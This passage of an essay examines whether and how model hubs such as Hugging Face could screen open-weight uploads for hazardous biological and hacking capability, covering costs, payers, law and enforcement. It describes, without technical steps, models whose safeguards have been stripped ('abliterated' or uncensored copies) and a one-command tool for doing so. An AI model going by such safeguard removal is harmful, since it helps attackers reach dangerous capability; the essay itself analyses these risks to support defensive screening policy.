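The 5.6 kilowatts is the maximum power of eight H100s, a common type of data-centre GPU. At that power, each kilogram emitted corresponds to about 5.3 GPU-hours. Testing two derivatives in the table with 8 billion parameters emitted 1.4 and 2.0 kilograms, so the tests took about 7.5 and 10.5 GPU-hours. These times are roughly 90 to 125 times the assumed five minutes, though the tests covered six benchmarks. Running the same tests on 500,000 such models would cost $7.5 million to $10.5 million.

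Kahana and colleagues claim that evaluating every uploaded model is "computationally infeasible", and point out that exhaustive testing could require billions of queries. Their own set of 2,500 questions would indeed mean 1.25 billion queries for 500,000 models. Most university groups couldn't afford the $10.5 million cost, but a large company or a government could, since it is less than a thousandth of the price that Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face. No one could fully evaluate every model, because there aren't enough experts.

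Wasted output is one cost that a simple estimate leaves out. On the leaderboard, models that hadn't learned when to stop sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the company paid for every token. A hazard screen should therefore cap the length of replies.

Screening software can also mark correct answers as wrong. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how, in February 2025, Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct mathematical answers in an unexpected format. The average score on that benchmark rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. In a hazard screen, the same fault could put a dangerous model's score below the threshold. If the screener kept every raw answer, it could mark them again without rerunning the models, but it would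 then have to protect an archive that included good answers to dangerous questions.

The leaderboard averaged about 15 models a day over roughly two years, far fewer than the 2,500 a day that a hub now gets. Human judging is slower still. LMArena's *two year celebration* (2025) counts just over 400 models evaluated in two years on a site where members of the public compare models' answers. The leaderboard also relied on people to submit models, which they did partly for the publicity. Makers of hazardous models would mostly not submit them, and any who did so for the publicity would be advertising the danger.

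In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended specialised, community-maintained leaderboards. Those may be good substitutes for people choosing a chatbot. But a hazard screen that closed after two years would leave every later upload unchecked, so it needs a funder committed to keeping it running.

### Why malware scanning is easier

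Hugging Face's malware scans show that a hub can automatically check a huge number of files. Malware is much easier to detect than hazardous capability, because it must contain executable instructions, which software can look for without running them.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched around 45,000 repositories on five hubs for dangerous code. Some models come with Python files that run on the user's computer when the model loads. The researchers identified the files that would run and checked only those, using three programs to look for known types of weakness and a fourth, YARA, to look for patterns typical of malicious software.

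No comparable check exists for a skill such as troubleshooting virus experiments, which has no known signature in the weights. A security analyst can confirm a malware alarm by reading the suspicious code, but an expert can confirm that a model is hazardous only by getting it to do something dangerous and judging how much that would help an attacker.

Siddiq and colleagues describe manual review as impractical at Hugging Face's scale and automated malware scanning as insufficient. Screening for hazardous capability is harder than scanning for malware, so these limits are a reason not to expect too much from it.

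The two kinds of check also differ in who has a reason to pay. Malware harms the person who downloads it, so companies that use public models will pay a security firm to scan them. A hazardous capability mainly harms other people, and the person who downloads the model may be the attacker. A company that uses the model to summarise documents has no commercial reason to find out whether it can also answer questions about virology.

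Running strangers' models also exposes the screener to malware. Code supplied with a model can have the same access to the computer as any other program, so the tests would have to run on isolated machines that the screener wipes afterwards. Refusing to run such code would be safer, but it would leave some models untested.

### The cost of a full evaluation

Size is one reason costs rise at the last stage. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The tester would need at least 13 GPUs, and in practice 16, which raises the price from $2 an hour to $32. In the leaderboard's table, ordinary benchmarks alone took about 120 GPU-hours for Yi-1.5-34B, which has 34 billion parameters, and about 990 GPU-hours, or nearly $2,000, for the most expensive model.

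The cost of screening a model depends more on the effort put into the evaluation than on the model's size. The table below gives rough prices for the parts of a full evaluation. The hours, wages and token price are assumptions. The token limit and the ten attempts follow the baseline in the joint exercise by governments' AI institutes, with each attempt assumed to use the full limit. The figure of 367 attempts is OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss on professional-level exercises.

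| Test | Assumptions | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Short automated test | 5 minutes on one GPU | $0.17 |
| Agentic hacking test | 100 tasks, 10 attempts each, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, $1 per million tokens | $2,500 |
| The same with more attempts | 367 attempts per task | $92,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | Two specialists for two weeks at $150 an hour | $24,000 |
| Novice trial on computers | 60 people for 20 hours at $40 an hour | $48,000 |
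| Novice trial in a laboratory | 60 people for 160 hours at $40 an hour | $384,000 |

The last two rows include only the participants' pay. A laboratory trial would also need benches, materials, supervisors and insurance, and the supervisors would have to replace dangerous organisms with harmless ones that present similar difficulties.

The first part of a hacking evaluation can be largely automatic, because an evaluator can tell fairly quickly whether a model has broken into a test computer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, explains in its essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that a model can find a flaw, write an exploit and operate directly within digital systems, whereas a biological attack requires materials, equipment and physical work. SecureBio also expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum, with no clear line. Testing whether a model has made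 novices somewhat better at laboratory work takes many people and careful comparison.

The two filters in the earlier hypothetical screen left 543 models for experts to evaluate. A hacking test with ten attempts per task, followed by red-teaming, would cost $26,500 per model, or about $14 million for all 543. Adding both novice trials would raise the total to about $249 million. If the filters' errors had a correlation of only 0.1, about 3,500 models would need evaluation, and the hacking test and red-teaming alone would cost $93 million.

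A sensible programme would stop testing most models early, and few would justify a laboratory trial. A longer automatic test for flagged models would also help. If the short test flagged 1 per cent of the 500,000 language models, giving each of those 5,000 another ten GPU-hours would cost $100,000, about as much as four of the cheaper expert evaluations.

### Who may hold the test material

Good tests of hazardous capability contain hazardous information. A question about a failed virus experiment may reveal little, but the answer key explains how to fix the experiment, and a strong model's answers could be even more useful. Sensitive material was removed from the public WMDP quiz before its release, which made the quiz safer to share but less like the tasks that worry experts.

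The law also limits who can do this work. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the federal government before holding the most dangerous pathogens. American export rules can treat sharing certain technical information with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the country. An international company or a volunteer project would therefore need legal advice, and probably restrictions on staff, before handling the most sensitive questions.

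SecureBio complains that outside evaluators' access to leading closed models varies by developer, and that companies often decide what the evaluators may test. With open weights, anyone can download the model, but few people are allowed to see the best tests, so it makes sense to bring the models to those who hold the tests. A government laboratory could download a flagged model, disconnect the computer and report only a rating.

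Putting sensitive questions to every model on a hub would be riskier, because the test would have to run on a large, shared cluster for weeks. The short test should therefore use less dangerous questions, or methods that produce no dangerous text, such as reading answer probabilities or activations.

### Possible payers

| Payer | Access | Money | Expertise | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | All files, logs and upload records | Spare computing; much more if Nvidia buys it | Automated testing | Reputation and users' trust |
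| Base-model developers | Their own training data and methods | Ample at the largest | Strong at the largest | Justifying a release |
| Government institutes | Public files and classified information | Public budgets | Hacking and weapons | National security |
| Uploaders | Their own training data | Often very little | Rarely any in hazards | Visibility |
| Independent researchers | Public files, within rate limits | Grants | Varies widely | Publications and public benefit |

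Hugging Face is best placed to run the early stages, since it has the files and has run a large testing programme before. Nvidia's purchase could make it much richer. When he announced the deal, Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, but he did not specifically promise to test for hazards.

The deal is also still pending. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies were keeping to that schedule, despite Huang's brief departure as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and that regulators still had to clear the purchase. One possible obstacle is a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face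 deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

That inquiry points to the main problem with making Hugging Face the sole judge, which is a conflict of interest. Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. It would be rating its own models alongside its competitors', and a "hazardous" rating could drive users away from a rival. Nvidia also sells the chips that open models run on, so it has a reason to rate leniently. Even without Nvidia, a hub benefits from uploads and would be paying for screening that could lead it to remove them.

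The developer of a base model could test it once, which would cover part of the work for thousands of derivatives. Developers know what was in the training data, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show that they can test a model this way before release. For a company that spends millions on training, a full evaluation is a small extra expense. But a developer that wants to release a model is poorly placed to decide how thoroughly to test it. Many developers are also small, have closed down or have no interest in screening, and none can foresee what capabilities someone else will add by training the model on private data.

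Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States are best suited to run and fund the last stage. They can work with secret information, and preventing attacks is a public good that nobody else has enough reason to pay for. CAISI has already evaluated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Those were prominent releases from a foreign company, however, and an institute may find it hard to justify paying to evaluate a fine-tune with three downloads. Governments' priorities can also change quickly, and their judgements of foreign models will face suspicion abroad. Their responses can be improvised too, as SecureBio's account of Claude Fable's release shows. Amid worries that users could get around the model's safeguards, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department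 later lifted the restrictions. An institute that paid for evaluations without an agreed procedure for acting on the results might waste much of the money.

Charging uploaders for the short test would cost them about 17 cents per model. It would follow the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay to check it, and commercial uploaders would hardly notice the charge. But hobbyists might move to another hub to avoid the paperwork, and hardly any could pay $26,500 if the test flagged their model. The hub would have to run the test itself on the uploaded files, because uploaders with something to hide could submit results from a different model.

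A voluntary scheme might work better for companies. SecureBio reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a system in which AI providers would submit their products to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval if they passed. It also proposes some legal protection for developers that submit to testing and address the risks it identifies. Both ideas would give reputable companies a reason to pay for screening, but a seal would give no such reason to someone who uploads a virology fine-tune anonymously.

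Independent researchers have produced most of what is known about models on the hub, including its family trees, its uncensored models and its little-known strong fine-tunes. They have no product to protect, and can test models that a company or government would prefer to ignore. But their funding usually ends with the project. A paper based on one month's snapshot does not cover the next month's 75,000 uploads, and most researchers cannot hold the most sensitive tests or remove a model.

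### One way to divide the work

No single payer has the access, money, expertise and motive to do everything, but each could do the part that suits it. Hugging Face would collect the metadata, trace lineage and run the short test in its own data centres. This would cost it about $800,000 in the first year, covering three engineers, the short test, a year of new uploads and a longer automatic test for 5,000 flagged models. An independent specialist organisation would write the questions and change them regularly, so that neither Hugging Face nor Nvidia could choose questions that favoured its own models.

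Developers of the leading open models would pay for a worst-case evaluation of each new parent model, but an independent evaluator would design and run it. Uploaders would say whether they had trained their model on data about pathogens or on hacking exercises, and would provide a working version of it.

Governments would pay for evaluations of the flagged fine-tunes and of important parent models whose developers refused. Evaluating 100 models a year with a hacking test and red-teaming would cost about $2.7 million, and putting five of them through both novice trials would add at least $2.2 million. A shared procedure would need to specify who tells the hub about a bad result and how quickly the hub responds.

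Independent researchers would check the system by planting known hazardous models in the queue and evaluating a sample of the models that passed the screen. They would need grants, an exemption from rate limits like Ai2's, and supervised access to the sensitive tests. Hugging Face shouldn't choose the sample or be able to block publication of the error rates, though the names of any dangerous models the researchers found would have to stay confidential.

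The government's share of the funding is the hardest to secure. Hugging Face could start the early stages with spare computing capacity and a small team, but without money for experts, it would end up with several thousand suspicious models that nobody had examined.

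## Why it has not happened

A lack of money can't fully explain why model hubs don't routinely screen for hazardous capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts Nvidia's offer at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million a year. The early stages of a screen would cost about $800,000, roughly 0.5 per cent of that revenue, which Hugging Face could afford. The last stage, expert evaluation of 543 flagged models, would cost more than 9 per cent, so Hugging Face has reason to leave it to somebody else.

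The other explanations concern the law, incentives, doubts about how much danger derivatives add, the lack of an agreed threshold, the risk of guiding attackers and the value of open models. Several of them are better reasons to keep hosting models than to skip testing them.

### What Hugging Face does now

Several projects have covered all or much of the hub, but none measured hazardous capability. Düzgün scanned every public repository for malware, Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees, Hugging Face's leaderboard measured ordinary skills such as mathematics, and 10a Labs searched for models without safeguards. A company or an intelligence agency could be running a capability screen in private. Hugging Face has at least considered the problem, since its staff wrote in *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) that they were researching which models and datasets had the highest potential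 for misuse, and taking steps to identify the riskiest models.

The system they described relies on users' reports. Anyone with an account can flag a repository, which opens a discussion on its page, and Hugging Face asks the owner to respond. If users flag a model as high-risk, staff decide case by case whether to show it less prominently, ask the owner to restrict access or make it private, or disable it.

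Reports work well when a visitor can see the problem on the model's page, but badly when the problem is a hidden ability. To report "assistant-v2", the virology fine-tune with a nearly empty card, a user would have to download it, ask it expert questions and recognise that the answers were good. A user who wanted such a model for an attack would not want to report it.

Hugging Face lets owners restrict access to a model, which it calls gating, so that people must accept the owner's conditions before downloading the files. This suits a laboratory that wants to know who is using its protein model, but it does little to limit a model whose owner wants it to spread. Stokel-Walker describes a gated copy of a leading open model. The copy's owner advertises that it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

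### Purpose and capability

Hugging Face's content policy mostly restricts models based on their purpose, while a screener wants to know what a model can do, whatever its maker intended. According to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, the policy bans content "designed to" disrupt, damage or break into computer systems and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

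A rule about purpose and a test of capability can give opposite results. A weak model breaks the rule if its uploader calls it a hacking tool, even though it may not help anyone. GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, but Z.ai released it as a general-purpose model, so it doesn't obviously break the rule. "assistant-v2" would pass because nothing on its page reveals a purpose.

The rule has practical advantages. A moderator can often apply it by reading a page, and it allows tools with both good and bad uses. If Hugging Face banned every model with a hazardous capability, it would have to remove GLM-5.3 and most of its derivatives, which many people use for ordinary programming.

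One clause is closer to a rule about capability. Hugging Face requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which quotes the August 2026 version. The clause applies regardless of the maker's purpose. ConductAtlas labels it as a clause for Australian users, and Australia is unusual in having online-safety standards that cover sites distributing AI models. A regulator can therefore probably get a hub to adopt rules about what models could do, although this clause makes uploaders responsible for reducing the risk and doesn't commit Hugging Face to testing anything.

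Hugging Face can already act on a test result. Its terms let it remove any content at its sole discretion, as ConductAtlas notes, and its policy allows it to moderate new machine-learning risks outside the listed categories.

Hugging Face's emphasis on consent may help explain why capability plays so small a part in its policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* stresses consent both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. Consent is a sensible basis for rules on explicit images and fake pictures of real people, but it offers little guidance on a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the victims neither use the hub nor appear in its files.

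### Uneven enforcement

Hugging Face doesn't apply even the rule about purpose consistently. In early October, it took down a model advertised for offensive hacking but left up others from the same uploader that were labelled only "unrestricted" or "abliterated", Stokel-Walker reported in *Transformer* on 11 November 2026. A rule about purpose could justify that distinction, though, since removing safeguards doesn't prove that a model is meant for attacks.

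Another uploader's model is harder to justify leaving up. It was still on the hub although its page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity. Its makers claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how rules on sexual content are similarly under-enforced. It found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, many with explicit file names, and judged that they broke Hugging Face's policy. A moderator could have found these with a simple search. A hub that doesn't act on what uploaders advertise is unlikely to look for capabilities they don't mention.

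Outside pressure has had more effect. 404 Media reports that Civitai banned models of real people because of pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle its card payments. Hugging Face has faced pressure over similar material. According to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, the group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the hub, and seven produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass safeguards. Regulators in the EU and the UK took an interest.

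Both cases involved identifiable victims, and the pressure came from organisations with power over the hub. A hazardous capability that nobody has used yet has no victims to complain. If screening prevents an attack, the people it protects will never know, while the hub will have paid for the tests and annoyed the uploaders whose models it flagged. Some of those uploaders could move to a competitor that doesn't screen. Removals would also be awkward for Nvidia, because Huang promised in September that Hugging Face would continue to support open models "from every model builder". He also said that more than 200,000 companies use the platform.

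These incentives explain much of why hubs don't screen models for hazardous capability, but they don't make screening impossible. Hugging Face already arranges malware scans, which also take resources and annoy some uploaders.

### Responsibility for a derivative in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the person or company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), if a developer uploads a model to a site that somebody else hosts, the developer, not the host, is the provider. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free models, so some hobbyists may fall outside it.

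Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as its indicator of such a change. It counts floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Operations above which the modifier becomes a provider |
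|---|---|
| How much computing its training took | One-third of that amount |
| Not the amount, but that the model has systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Not the amount, and the model has no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² |

Very few fine-tunes come near these thresholds. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so for a given model, the one-third rule compares the number of tokens each developer used. Suppose a parent model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and someone fine-tunes it on 10,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all. To become a provider, that person would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. The fine-tune takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is also about 7,000 times too few for the lowest fixed threshold. Quantising or merging a model needs little or no training, so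 it would not reach the threshold either.

The one-third rule in effect screens models using computing power as an easily obtained signal. Its recall for hazardous fine-tunes is likely to be very poor, because a small, well-chosen dataset can change one dangerous skill a great deal. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, spent less than $80 to restore what filtering had removed from their largest protein model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

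The parent model's provider still has its own duties. If the model has systemic risk, which the Commission presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks throughout its life, even if the weights are open. The Commission won't accept added safeguards as grounds for exempting such a model. This is consistent with the argument for rating a parent model by what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards.

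The Commission also treats all versions a provider develops from one initial training run as the same model. If GLM-5.2 counted as a model with systemic risk, Z.ai's duty to assess it would extend to the hacking skill that GLM-5.3 gained from later training. But when someone else fine-tunes a model, the Commission sometimes treats them as a provider, because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effect of very large modifications. This implies that the developer can foresee the effect of smaller ones. Worst-case tests of the original model make that more realistic, but no developer can anticipate every private dataset used for fine-tuning.

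Most biological AI tools probably fall outside these rules. The Commission's indicator of a general-purpose model is training that took more than 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Protein models usually can't generate any of these, although *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues for including the protein model ESM3.

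Enforcement is also at an early stage. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers only on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. These discussions are unlikely to include someone who has uploaded a single fine-tune.

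### American law and the duties of hosts

The best-known American state laws on advanced AI also focus on the developers of the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The virology fine-tune would need about 20 million times as much computing to reach California's threshold. Most of the act's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also targets large developers. Neither law requires a hub to test the models it hosts.

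The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and hosts can lose their protection from liability if they know about such content and leave it up. But a model that is good at virology is probably not illegal content, and the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store. Only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the wider risks of their services. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below that level, although the law also counts visitors without accounts. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but courts might treat a model differently from a comment or a photograph.

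So these laws don't require the uploader or host of a typical derivative to test it for hazardous capability, and the parent model's developer has to test only the parent. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* tells uploaders that their obligations mostly involve documentation, disclosure, and existing copyright and privacy rules.

The lack of a legal duty is a strong explanation for why uploaders and hubs don't screen models. It can't be the only one, because none of these laws requires hubs to scan every upload for malware either, and some hubs do so anyway.

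### The belief that derivatives add little

Someone could reasonably think testing the main parent models is enough. Many derivatives are compressed copies or have only had their safeguards removed, so they are no more capable than their parents.

GLM-5.3's hacking skill and the little-known fine-tunes that excel at mathematics show that further training can add substantial capability. It makes sense to test parent models first, but also to test some fine-tunes.

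Nobody knows what share of fine-tunes surpass their parent models in a hazardous skill. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen fine-tunes could show whether the share is as high as 5 per cent or below 1 per cent. Until somebody does this, hubs can keep assuming that such models are too rare to justify screening, and without screening they are unlikely to find evidence against that assumption.

### The missing threshold

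Unlike the presence of a trojan in a file, hazardous capability comes in degrees, so a moderator would need a threshold, and people draw the line in different places. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known threats. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects this level to change over time.

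The EU's definition would work badly on a hub. An open model that trails the best closed ones by four months might not match the most advanced models, yet it could be the most dangerous model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

Although a hub needs an agreed threshold before it can remove models fairly, it can find out which models are the most capable without one. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 biological tools without an international definition of danger, and the US government's CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Experts could examine the highest-ranked models while the debate about thresholds continues. Their results would probably improve that debate, because few fine-tunes have been measured so far.

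### Publishing a ranking

A public ranking of hazardous models could help attackers, but how much depends on whether they would have found the models anyway. Anthropic and CAISI both published assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but any attacker who follows AI news would already have known it was a strong model.

Publicly listing an obscure fine-tune as hazardous could draw attention to it. Suppose a model gets 15 downloads a month, all from people who are curious or who clicked on it by mistake. If a public list described it as giving expert-level help with virus experiments, the list might do more harm than the model had done in a year of obscurity. Even a notice that a hub had removed it could prompt people to look for copies. A reporter used two researchers' spreadsheet of models deleted from Civitai to trace the reposted versions, and a collector could have done the same.

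Security researchers who find a flaw in a program face a similar problem. They usually tell its maker privately and publish the details after a fix is available. Nobody can fix a model that is already on other people's computers, so publication may never become safe. A hub could still disable its own copy, tell the few organisations able to respond, and publish only totals, such as how many models it had tested and how many it had missed in an audit. The biological index already withholds the names of the tools it rated.

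The risk of guiding attackers to dangerous models is a good reason to keep some screening results confidential, but not to forgo screening, since attackers can rent computers and test the models themselves. Confidentiality does make the work less attractive to independent researchers, who need publications to advance their careers and win grants.

### The value of open models

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, its security team tried to analyse the evidence with leading closed models. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the providers' safeguards blocked the material because it contained attack code and malicious commands. The team used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. If hubs had removed every model capable of analysing exploits, the team would not have had this option.

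This is good evidence that capable open models are valuable, but weaker evidence for distributing copies without safeguards, because OpenMined says the team used GLM-5.2 itself and does not mention such a copy.

Experts disagree about those copies. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Stokel-Walker's report, summarises several views. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, says that most demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, sees clear risks in giving the models away but accepts that they help professionals investigate security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and points out that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish abliteration, wants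 people to be able to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

Data from 10a Labs allow a partial check of Weidmann's claim. The lab found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The data count applications rather than users, so most demand could still be legitimate, but a quarter is too large a share to dismiss.

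The case for openness is mainly an argument against removing models. Testing a model doesn't remove it, and defenders might welcome the results, since a security team that needs an open model quickly would want to know which one is best at analysing attacks. Uploaders may still oppose testing because they expect removals to follow, which is reasonable if the hub hasn't said in advance what it will do with the results.

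### What a flag could achieve

A screen has little value if nobody can do anything about the models it finds. The strongest evidence for this objection comes from 10a Labs, which counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals and at least 1,011 redistributed copies, but only 24 per cent of the producers did both. If Hugging Face takes down an original, copies will usually remain under other people's accounts.

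Copies also spread to other sites. Of the applications in the study, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their documentation, while 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The researchers didn't cover private channels or ModelScope, a large Chinese hub, so they probably undercounted the copies.

Replacements are also easy to make. Since late 2025, a free tool has let people remove a model's safeguards with a single command. People uploaded about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

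A hub would have to act quickly, before users copy a model. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the five infected models were downloaded 2,428 times before their removal, though one account had uploaded two of them only in the last week of November. Advance notice gives users more time to make copies. According to 404 Media, Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted its models of real people, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them.

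But three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, and at least one of them runs a partly automated system that takes requests from users. Much of the copying of flagged models might stop if the operators of such systems agreed to check each model against a confidential blocklist, or if Hugging Face checked their uploads. Other people could take over the copying, though. They may already have done so for one of the three accounts, whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data.

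Removal also makes a model harder to get, even when copies survive. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between that and offering the result to everyone. Suppose a hacking model gets 100 downloads a week, or 5,200 a year, and a hub removes it after two weeks. If 60 per cent of the 5,000 people who would have downloaded it during the rest of the year find copies elsewhere, the removal prevents 2,000 downloads. That is worthwhile if harm grows with the number of users. It offers much less protection against someone planning a biological attack, who would probably be among the 3,000 willing to keep looking.

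The figures on copying also come from popular models. A virology fine-tune with a meaningless name and three downloads may have no copies at all, unless an automated converter has made one. Taking it down early could remove it almost completely from public circulation. Removal could therefore work best on obscure models with new abilities, which are the models a screen is most needed to find.

A flag can be useful even if the hub removes nothing. Anthropic's researcher used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a popular browser, and the browser's maker could fix them once it knew about them. If software companies learned which kinds of attack an open model was good at, they could repair the most exposed programs first, and hospitals or power companies could install urgent updates sooner.

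A warning would help more slowly in biology than in software, where a company can sometimes protect its users within days. A government couldn't protect a population that quickly, but it would know about the model before an attack. It could ask companies that make DNA to order to check certain requests more carefully, or ask Hugging Face who had uploaded the model and when.
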